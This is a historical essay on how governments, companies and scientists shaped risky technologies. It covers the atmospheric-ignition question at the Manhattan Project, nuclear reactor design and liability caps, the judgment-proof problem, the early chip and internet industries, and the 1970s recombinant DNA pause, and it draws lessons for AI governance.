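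This trip probably took place in 1942, although Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates it to July 1943. Hans Bethe, who was at the Berkeley meeting, remembered the year as 1942 in an interview published in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) also places Teller's question in 1942.

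Bethe did the first check and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked it out more carefully. Fusing nitrogen would heat the air around it, but very hot air also loses energy, mostly as radiation that escapes. If the air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The physicists found that it would, even assuming that nitrogen fuses much more easily than anyone expected.

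The best-known version of this calculation is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first test explosion. In another post on Restricted Data, Wellerstein says he isn't sure the physicists relied on exactly the same reasoning before the test. He has seen references to a 1943 report but not the report itself. He also points out that, at the end of LA-602, the three physicists called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was "highly desirable".

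They were right about the atmosphere. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. It is much less clear how large a risk the project's leaders would have accepted if the calculation had been less reassuring.

The only reported figure is disputed. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement that Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

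Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, since LA-602 does not estimate a probability. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected the article. Bethe believed that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but when Kent contacted him in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Nautilus raises a further doubt because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

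Kent's point about expected harm applies whether or not the story is true. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations. Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable limits well before a risky experiment and involving experts who have no stake in it. There is no sign that the Manhattan Project did either. Teller raised the question, and he, Bethe, Konopinski and Marvin checked it, but all four worked on the bomb. Compton, Oppenheimer, Groves or the president could have delayed the test.

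It isn't clear how much the politicians knew. A reader's comment on Wellerstein's post says, citing Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, that no record shows the scientists telling civilian leaders about the danger. The claim is second-hand, and missing records don't prove that the leaders weren't told, but it would fit with how few people knew about the project. In Germany, a cruder version of the worry reached the country's leaders. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely and did not get a clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". According to Nautilus, though, Germany never pursued a bomb with much conviction because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

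Outside criticism came only after the war. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prize-winning physicist who was not a nuclear specialist, warned that an underwater test might set off fusion in the sea. As an outsider, he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. His warning reached Groves. Wellerstein wonders on Restricted Data whether it prompted LA-602, but his only evidence is the timing.

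Manhattan Project scientists seriously investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had an unusually strong reason to get the answer right, because a mistake would have killed them along with everyone else. They had weaker reasons to worry about harm that would fall only on others. The Army did not warn people living near the Trinity test site, and radioactive fallout drifted over their land.

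### The scientists' protests

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and some of the scientists in Chicago no longer saw why the US should use the bomb. In June seven of them, led by James Franck, argued in a report to the government that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control of nuclear weapons much harder to negotiate. They proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. That month four other physicists, Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

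In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves's office held it until 1 August, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Truman probably never saw it.

Neither document changed the decision. In 1939 Szilard told officials something they did not know, and he only needed them to act on it. In 1945 they had the bomb and had heard the arguments, and other scientists with better access were giving the opposite advice. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude in a report on these events that the only reliable way to affect such a decision is to be the person who makes it. In *Linkpost*, a review of their report, Langosco (2022) is not fully convinced, but accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they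 deal with.

The stronger conclusion seems overstated, because scientists had more success after the war, when they could argue in public. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. In 1946 Congress instead created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency. Private foundations later paid for independent research on nuclear risk, so critics no longer depended entirely on the government they were criticising.

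### How the Navy chose the commercial reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly on reactors. The Navy had settled on a design by the time Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954.

A reactor needs something to carry heat away from the fuel, and most types also need something to slow the neutrons so the chain reaction continues. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. In the 1950s Britain and France were building reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry the heat. Canada was developing one that used heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Nobody knew which type would produce the cheapest or safest electricity.

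Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, needed an engine small enough for a submarine and reliable enough for long voyages. He chose a light-water reactor, which Westinghouse built, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955. The AEC wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show that America was ahead in peaceful uses of atomic energy. Rickover's team had been designing a reactor for an aircraft carrier until the government cancelled the project, and they adapted the design for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station began producing electricity in December 1957.

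In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan explains why the Navy's choice lasted. Engineers learn from every reactor they build, so the next one of the same type is cheaper and less likely to go wrong. A type with a head start therefore attracts more orders, and each order increases its lead. Economists call this lock-in, and it can happen even if another type would have done better with the same amount of practice.

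Westinghouse and General Electric increased light water's lead in the 1960s by selling light-water power stations at fixed prices, often at a loss. France dropped its own gas-cooled design and switched to light water at the end of that decade. Canada kept heavy water, but most of the world's power reactors now use light water.

Cowan also argues that light water was probably not the best technology. This is hard to establish, because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers. Britain kept working on gas cooling, and its second generation of reactors was very late and far over budget, so the Navy may have saved American electricity companies from a worse choice. There is much better evidence that a military customer determined the design, for reasons that had little to do with generating electricity on land. This extends Leung's point about states as customers, because the Navy influenced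 power stations it never bought.

The choice also affected safety. Fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and it can melt if the cooling fails. A large power station has far more of this heat to remove than a submarine does. Alvin Weinberg, who had helped invent the light-water reactor and ran the government's laboratory at Oak Ridge, pressed the AEC to take the hazard more seriously as companies built bigger stations. The AEC was slow to reduce it, and had a reason not to want his warnings because it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Weinberg lost his job in 1973. The next year Congress abolished the AEC and gave the regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

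### Price-Anderson

Companies were slow to build reactors after 1954 because they worried that one accident could ruin them. Even by pooling their resources, insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for each power station.

The AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate how bad a reactor accident could be. Brookhaven's report of March 1957, known as WASH-740, considered a large reactor about 30 miles from a city of a million people. In its worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. There was no real experience from which to calculate the probability, but the experts who were willing to guess put the chance of a major accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year.

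Brookhaven's figures suggested that a reactor accident was very unlikely but that no company could afford one. A Westinghouse executive told Congress that his company could not risk its financial stability for one relatively small project. In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required the owner of a large reactor to buy $60 million of insurance and committed the government to pay up to another $500 million. The act capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

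Companies probably did fear entering without the law, since DuPont had wanted similar protection in 1942, when it was giving up any profit. But those who told Congress that companies needed the law stood to benefit from it, and without it companies might still have entered, but later or with smaller stations. When opponents challenged the Act in court, the judges found that the stations in question would probably not have been built without it. The Supreme Court accepted this finding in 1978 and upheld the law.

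Congress has since moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Each station now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large US reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, this brings the cap to about $16 billion. Brookhaven's $7 billion estimate would be roughly $80 billion at today's prices, about five times the cap. Congress has extended the Act to 2065.

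### The judgment-proof problem

The cap illustrates a more general problem. Courts can order a company to pay for the harm it does, which gives it a reason to be careful, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call someone who is too poor to be worth suing "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell worked out that companies in this position take too little care and engage in too many dangerous activities.

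Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm.

- Expected harm to everyone: $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million a year.
- Expected loss to the company: $10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million a year.

A safety measure that halved the chance of the accident would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $500,000. If the measure cost $5 million a year, it would prevent ten times its cost in harm, but a company that considered only its own losses would refuse it. Larger fines wouldn't help, because the company would already lose everything in the accident.

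Switching from strict liability to a negligence rule helps a little. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so being careful removes its whole liability. Shavell showed that companies with fairly small assets will then still take proper care. The switch makes no difference in this example, because the $5 million measure costs more than the entire $1 million the company expects to lose.

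The reactor owners of 1957 were in much the same position, since their insurance covered less than 1% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case, close to the proportion in the example. Abolishing the cap on their liability would have made little difference. Japanese law sets no such cap, yet the claims after the 2011 Fukushima accident far exceeded what the reactors' owner, Tepco, could pay. In 2012 the Japanese government had to rescue the company and take control of it.

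### What narrows the gap

The calculation leaves out several things that make companies more careful. One is that a nuclear accident usually destroys the reactor, whether or not it hurts anyone else. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion. An owner who expected to pay neighbours nothing would still have wanted to avoid the clean-up bill. But the incentive to protect the reactor helps the public only when the same precautions protect both.

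An inspector can shut down a poor company's dangerous reactor as easily as a rich company's. But the regulator has to know what is dangerous and be willing to act, and the record of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) before 1974 shows that a government agency may have its own reasons to avoid bad news.

Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for the risk in advance. In the example, cover for the full $1 trillion would cost at least $100 million a year, and an insurer that could see the company's precautions would charge less if they were better. The saving would cover the cost of the $5 million measure. Shavell found that this works only if the insurer can observe the precautions. If it can't, compulsory insurance may make the company less careful, because the insurer now covers even the losses the company could have paid itself. More fundamentally, no insurer has $1 trillion, and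 the whole private market offers American reactors only half a billion dollars each.

Reputation can matter too, particularly when the public blames a whole industry for one company's accident. American reactor owners also have a direct financial interest in each other's safety, because they must all help pay after a large accident. Months after the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute to inspect and rate one another's stations. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits the institute with real improvements and says it achieved them largely by embarrassing the managers of badly run stations in front of their peers. This is probably the best evidence that companies can police one another, though they started only after an accident had frightened them. Reputation is a weaker protection against a kind of disaster that has never happened, because careless companies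 still have the same record as careful ones.

These pressures make the gap for nuclear power smaller than the hundredfold gap in the example, but they don't remove it. Most of the narrowing came from regulators or from laws that forced companies to share the costs. Governments have a similar problem. A state can pay far more compensation than a company, but the officials who decide to take a risk don't pay it themselves, and nobody could have claimed compensation if the Manhattan Project had ignited the atmosphere.

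### The nuclear comparison in AI research

Researchers on AI policy often draw on this history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so and sorted them into four groups, covering the technology's early development, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She finds that the comparison is useful mainly for providing concepts, warning about what failed, and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It rarely supplies a policy that could be copied directly.

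Secrecy is one of the disputed lessons. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) examines how Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind and there would be little time left. Grace was somewhat more positive about secrecy, because Szilard's efforts had at least made physicists think about how others might use their work.

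The failure of international control is a more widely accepted warning. In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Another describes it as encouraging that governments seriously considered such a plan at all, and suggests that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals possible. Both readings can be true, but one failed negotiation can't show how likely the next is to succeed.

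The works on safety rules are more optimistic. One recommends that AI developers should have to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed threshold, as nuclear operators do. Others propose a single regulator with technical expertise. Hatz cites only one work on liability, which examines making operators responsible, limiting what they owe, and requiring insurance or a government guarantee. She included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so her review shows how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but not whether aviation or medicine would be a better one.

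The works she reviewed often mention that private companies dominate AI, while the state controlled nuclear technology from early on. Some people have proposed a government-led AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. In 1942, however, the US Army was the only customer for the bomb and DuPont did not want the business, whereas AI companies have many customers besides the government and want to keep them.

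## Microchips and the internet

Microchips, like the atomic bomb, at first had hardly any customers except a government. The US government bought practically all the chips that American companies sold in 1962, but only 37% by 1968. Companies had invented the chip, largely with their own money. The internet developed in nearly the opposite way. Government agencies paid for the research and chose the design, and companies took over once it worked.

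### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

A microchip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon containing many transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. Three physicists invented the transistor in 1947 at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which wanted better switches for its exchanges. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) finds no evidence that military demand did much to prompt the invention. Bell Labs feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor, so it told them only a week before the public announcement.

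Few companies could afford research like this. In 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people, including about 1% of all scientists and engineers in the US, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its managers supported basic science because nobody knew which parts of it would eventually help with telephones. They could wait for results because AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return, so telephone users paid for much of the research, and no rival could undercut AT&T by skipping the research.

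AT&T's monopoly also kept other manufacturers out. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered the company vital to national defence. In 1956 the Justice Department and AT&T agreed to a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all those in force in the US. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

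Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) tested whether the 1956 decree led to more innovation. They matched AT&T's patents with similar patents owned by others, and used citations to compare how often later inventions built on each group. If other companies began citing AT&T's patents more than the matched ones after 1956, the decree was probably the reason. They found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

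In the 2017 version, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase in citations at 17%, or about 1,000, over the first five years. Start-ups and individual inventors cited the patents 32% more, and large, old companies only about 6% more. Makers of telephone equipment gained little from the free patents because AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. AT&T also moved its own research towards telecommunications, the only business it could now enter, so the government changed the direction of research without paying for any of it.

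A citation is a rough measure, since it doesn't show how valuable the new invention was. The study also misses some of the effect on the transistor, because AT&T had begun to license those patents in 1952, three years into the lawsuit, and had held symposia to teach other companies how to use them. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, find that the transistor spread much faster afterwards. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, later called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial chip industry. If he was right, the threat of a judgment had opened up the most valuable technology before the case was settled.

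### Who invented the chip

In the 1950s the US armed forces used electronic equipment with more and more separate parts, and any part or connection could fail. This was a serious problem, and all three services paid for possible solutions. The Army spent $26 million on stacking small components into modules, mainly at the electronics company RCA. The Navy tried printing circuits as thin films. The Air Force wanted "molecular electronics", in which a single block of material would do the work of a whole circuit without containing anything that corresponded to the usual parts.

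Companies, rather than any of these programmes, produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby built the first working one in 1958 at Texas Instruments, making all the parts of the circuit from semiconductor material. He did this without government money, though he knew the armed forces were interested. The next year Robert Noyce, at Fairchild Semiconductor in California, worked out how to connect the parts by laying metal over the chip's surface, so nobody had to wire them by hand.

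In Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from the mid-1960s, however, General Bernard Schriever attributed the chip's birth and growth directly to the Defense Department's policies, the Air Force's management and industry's response. He had a reason to say this, since others had criticised the programme. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract, but only after Kilby had built his circuit. A 1977 MIT study, quoted by Slomovic, found that almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence projects.

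The armed forces still influenced the direction of the technology because companies knew what the military would buy. Early transistors were made of germanium, which stopped working properly at high temperatures. Silicon tolerated heat better, and military buyers were willing to pay its higher price. In 1954 a silicon transistor cost $23.95 and a germanium one $3.56, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Some direct funding also mattered. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that the NSA gave Fairchild substantial funding to develop low-power chips.

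### How government orders made chips cheap

Private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use them in its new line of computers. NASA took the risk in 1962 and chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

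The economist John Tilton published the best-known figures for government purchases in 1971. His figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Sales to the US government ($ million) | Sales to other customers ($ million) | Total US chip sales ($ million) | Government share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 94 |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 41 | 85 |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 79 | 72 |
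| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 148 | 53 |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 228 | 43 |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 312 | 37 |

Prices fell quickly over the same period. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) reports that the Apollo engineers paid $43.50 each for their first hundred Fairchild chips in early 1962. The chips in the first version of the Apollo computer cost $20–30 each on average. By November 1965, a chip that had cost $4 a year earlier often sold for a dollar, according to *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (Electronics World, 1965). *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (FedTech, 2018) quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan's figures of $32 for a chip in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971. These prices are for different chips, so they don't form a single series, but they all point to a very large fall.

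Government orders helped by giving companies a buyer for their expensive early chips. A manufacturer processes a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into many identical chips, some of which don't work. Suppose a wafer costs $400 to process and holds 200 chips. If 10 of them work, each working chip costs $40, but if 100 work, each costs $4. Engineers raise the proportion that work, known as the yield, mostly through practice, so a company has to make a lot of expensive chips before it can make cheap ones.

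In 1963, Fairchild was struggling to supply microchips for Apollo because a long stage in a very hot furnace was damaging the silicon. A technician suggested a new way of growing layers on the wafer, and yields rose more than 25-fold. The large order had given the company a pressing reason to look for a solution, though it didn't guarantee that anyone would find one.

According to Slomovic, the way the government bought chips helped too. It paid companies as the work progressed, so they didn't need to finance it all themselves. It wanted at least two suppliers for each chip, which spread the knowledge of how to make it. It also tested the chips thoroughly and told the makers what went wrong.

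These purchases probably sped up the technology more than they changed its direction. It's hard to know how much time they saved. Computer makers would have wanted small, reliable circuits eventually, and prices fell partly because of techniques Fairchild had developed before the large orders. But IBM's decision suggests that private demand would have been weak for several more years.

### Did two programmes buy nearly every chip?

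*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) states that Apollo and Minuteman used over 95% of the chips made in 1965. Tilton's figures contradict this, because they show that the entire US government bought only 72% of chips by value that year.

Figures for the two programmes suggest a much smaller share. Electronics World reported that the company making the Minuteman II guidance system bought $16 million worth of chips in 1965, about 20% of Tilton's total. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20–30 each, which comes to $4–6 million. Even if NASA had bought all of these in 1965, the two programmes would have accounted for at most 28% of sales. A later version of the Apollo computer used another 800,000 chips, but its design went to the manufacturer only in July 1965. Counting chips instead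 of dollars probably wouldn't give a larger share, because the armed forces tended to pay more for each device.

The 95% may be a garbled version of Tilton's figure for 1963, when the government as a whole bought 94%, but this is only a guess. Laws's claim that Apollo took 60% of American chip production in 1963 also looks high. 60% of Tilton's total would be $9.6 million, more than the cost of all the chips in the first Apollo computers.

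Tilton's figures aren't certain. He put the government's share of chip sales in 1964 at 85%, while Electronics World put the military's share at about 65%. The magazine relied on what companies reported, and may not have counted NASA's purchases as military. On either figure, the government bought most of the chips in 1964, but its share had fallen below half by 1967, according to Tilton.

### Commercial buyers take over

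The government doubled its spending on chips between 1965 and 1968, but private customers' spending grew about ninefold. The computer maker Burroughs planned to buy 20 million chips for a single range of machines, about 20 times as many as the whole Apollo computer programme used. Laws recounts that the leading manufacturers then lost interest in Apollo's exacting requirements. Philco, a Ford Motor Company subsidiary that wanted to get back into the business, made most of the later Apollo chips.

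In 1971 Intel introduced the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on one chip, which it had first designed for a Japanese maker of desk calculators. Office and home electronics soon mattered far more to chip makers than missiles did. By 1977 the US government was buying only 12% of American semiconductors.

In 1979 the Defense Department tried to regain some influence with a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. Its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The participating companies met their technical goals, but Slomovic found that by 1988 only one weapon system, a jet, was receiving the new chips. Intel had refused to join and was developing an advanced chip of its own. Some participants complained that secrecy rules kept them from selling what they had learned to commercial customers. The government had kept its laboratories and much of its research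 money, but chip makers no longer needed its orders, which supports Leung's point about customers.

### ARPA and the universities design the internet

The internet began at ARPA, the Defense Department agency now called DARPA, which also funded much of the early research on artificial intelligence. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted the universities he was funding to share their expensive computers over a network.

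ARPA chose packet switching, in which computers break a message into small blocks, send each one separately and reassemble them at the other end. Paul Baran had developed a version of this at RAND, a non-profit research institute, with money from the Air Force, which wanted communications that could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies had the same idea independently at a British government laboratory. By Baran's account, AT&T's engineers told him it could never work, and the company would not build it for the Air Force. AT&T had a vast network that gave each call its own continuous line. Its monopoly had paid for the transistor, but it also gave the company little reason to replace that network.

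ARPA paid a company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, to build the switching equipment. In late 1969 it connected the first four sites, three universities and the Stanford Research Institute. ARPA left the sites to decide how their computers would exchange data, and graduate students wrote many of the early rules.

In 1974 Vint Cerf, at Stanford, and Robert Kahn, at ARPA, published a way to join separate networks even if they used different equipment. Their method became TCP/IP, the set of rules, or protocols, that computers on the internet still use. ARPA made its own network, the ARPANET, switch to TCP/IP in January 1983. It also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to improve the Unix operating system, and Berkeley's version included the new protocols. AT&T had developed Unix at Bell Labs and licensed it cheaply to universities because the 1956 decree kept the company out of the computer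 business.

ARPA and the researchers it funded therefore set the internet's direction, but the government later failed to change it. In 1988 the US government announced that federal offices would have to buy equipment that supported OSI, a rival set of protocols from the international standards organisations. Few good OSI products existed, and many offices already had TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. As with the Clipper chip, government orders had not persuaded enough other buyers.

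### The web and the handover to companies

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) sped up the internet's growth in the 1980s by paying for a national network that joined universities across the country. The NSF banned most commercial traffic because taxpayers were funding the network for research and education. Companies built their own networks alongside it, and in April 1995 the NSF shut down its main network and commercial carriers took over.

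By then the World Wide Web had given people a new reason to go online. Tim Berners-Lee had designed it at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund. In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the web software, so anyone could use or change it without paying. Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota, was then more popular, but the university had just announced that it would charge some users. Many people moved to the web. CERN's decision probably helped, but a research centre at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, in the same year, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

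After 1995, companies mostly led the internet's development. They paid for the cables, sold the connections and created most of the services that people wanted. They had much less freedom to change the basic design, because a company that altered the protocols on its own would have cut its customers off from everyone else.

Non-profit bodies maintain that shared design. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which began in 1986 as a meeting of government-funded researchers, writes the internet's main technical standards. Anyone can take part, and its standards are voluntary. Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium at MIT in 1994, with support from DARPA and the European Commission. In 2004 it began requiring its members to license, free of charge, any patents that its standards depend on, much as the 1956 decree had required of AT&T. In 1998 the US government arranged for a third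 body, ICANN, to manage internet names and addresses, and kept some oversight of it until 2016.

These bodies are the clearest case so far of non-profits influencing the direction of a technology. Governments helped to start them, and companies employ most of the engineers who do the work, but the bodies gave competing companies a place to agree on rules that none of them owned.

### Why the internet was not secure

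David Clark, who led much of the technical work on the internet in the 1980s, listed the designers' goals in order of importance in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The first was to connect existing networks, and the second was to keep the network working if parts of it failed. Keeping track of who used the network came last, and the list did not include protection against malicious users.

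The designers had understandable reasons for this. The early users were a few hundred researchers, many of whom knew each other, and the main difficulty was getting the network to work at all. Encryption would have further slowed computers that were already slow. The NSA was the agency with the most expertise in protecting communications, but it was little help to the network's designers. Cerf has said that he worked with the NSA on a secure version in the 1970s but could not share it with his university colleagues because the technology was classified.

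In 1967 Willis Ware, at RAND, warned that sharing computers over communication lines would let outsiders reach private information. In 1973 Robert Metcalfe, one of the ARPANET's engineers, told his colleagues that many users' passwords were easy to guess and that high-school students had already broken in. But each site managed its own computers, and no one had both the job and the authority to fix these problems at every site.

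On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It got in through flaws in common Unix programs, including Berkeley's, and by guessing passwords. Morris apparently didn't mean to cause damage. But he worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers appear to be infected already, so he programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even when a computer appeared to be infected. The copies piled up until many machines were unusable. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet, but this was little more than a guess.

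Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analysed the worm and had fixes within about a day. They had trouble distributing the fixes because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, and nobody had a list of people to call. Within weeks DARPA paid for a permanent team to handle such emergencies, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). It was based at the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department research centre that Carnegie Mellon University runs. The government paid for this safety work and a university did it, as with much of the research behind the internet.

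CERT collected reports of security flaws, told the companies responsible and published warnings, but it could not make a company fix anything. At first it usually kept a flaw secret until the company had a fix ready, and critics complained that this let companies take as long as they liked. From 1993 some researchers published flaws themselves on a mailing list called Bugtraq, to embarrass companies into acting. In 2000 CERT announced that it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready.

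Customers had more power over the companies. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to consider switching to a competitor's product. Four months later Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features.

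## Genetic engineering and the human genome

Genetic engineers warned about the dangers of their own experiments in the technology's first years, before it had hurt anyone, whereas the internet's designers left most of its security problems for later. The genetic engineers also stopped some of their work while they decided what to do, and the NIH then turned their advice into rules. But the NIH could only bind people who took its money, and companies that didn't were soon doing some of the most important work.

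### The 1974 pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Then Berg's student Janet Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA. According to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, the hazards had seemed a distant possibility until then because the work was so difficult.

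In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers, and they asked the NIH to write guidelines. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the most useful method. They could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

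Self-restraint of this kind is rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists only six cases that somewhat resemble AI development, including this one and Szilard's campaign for secrecy in 1939. It suggests that restraint is more likely when the field is small, when respected scientists support it, and when the government might otherwise step in. Six cases can't prove this, but the 1974 pause fits. The people who asked for it ran many of the laboratories that could have broken it, whereas in 1939 one laboratory's refusal was enough to end the agreement on uranium.

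### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Nearly all were scientists. In *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), one of the four non-scientists recalls that their job was to tell the scientists how severe the sanctions would be if a dangerous organism escaped.

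Berg noticed that the scientists acknowledged the danger of others' experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. One participant warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash or legislation. Luis Campos, a historian of science, says that the meeting didn't begin to set guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability and leaks from laboratories. Ornes (2026) quotes him calling the meeting "incredibly messy and human" in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (*MIT Technology Review*). The scientists may well have acted partly from conscience, but they also feared what courts and politicians would do.

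They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that nobody should yet do the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the same principle.

Katja Grace, who had studied Szilard for MIRI, also wrote a case study of Asilomar. People sometimes cite the meeting as proof that scientists can spot the dangers of a new technology early and reduce them, and Grace wanted to check this. She interviewed Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore, as well as the geneticist George Church. The scientists do seem to have spotted possible dangers early, since they acted before there had been any accident, but it is much harder to show that they reduced them. Most of the experiments they worried about turned out to be safer than they feared, so there may have been little risk to reduce.

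### Why the rules did not bind companies

The NIH funds research but does not regulate it, so it could enforce its guidelines on recombinant DNA only by withdrawing grants from those who broke them. Other federal agencies made the guidelines a condition of their own grants, but companies that paid for their own research did not have to comply. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have extended the rules to everyone. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, including some who had supported the earlier pause in recombinant DNA research, and none became law.

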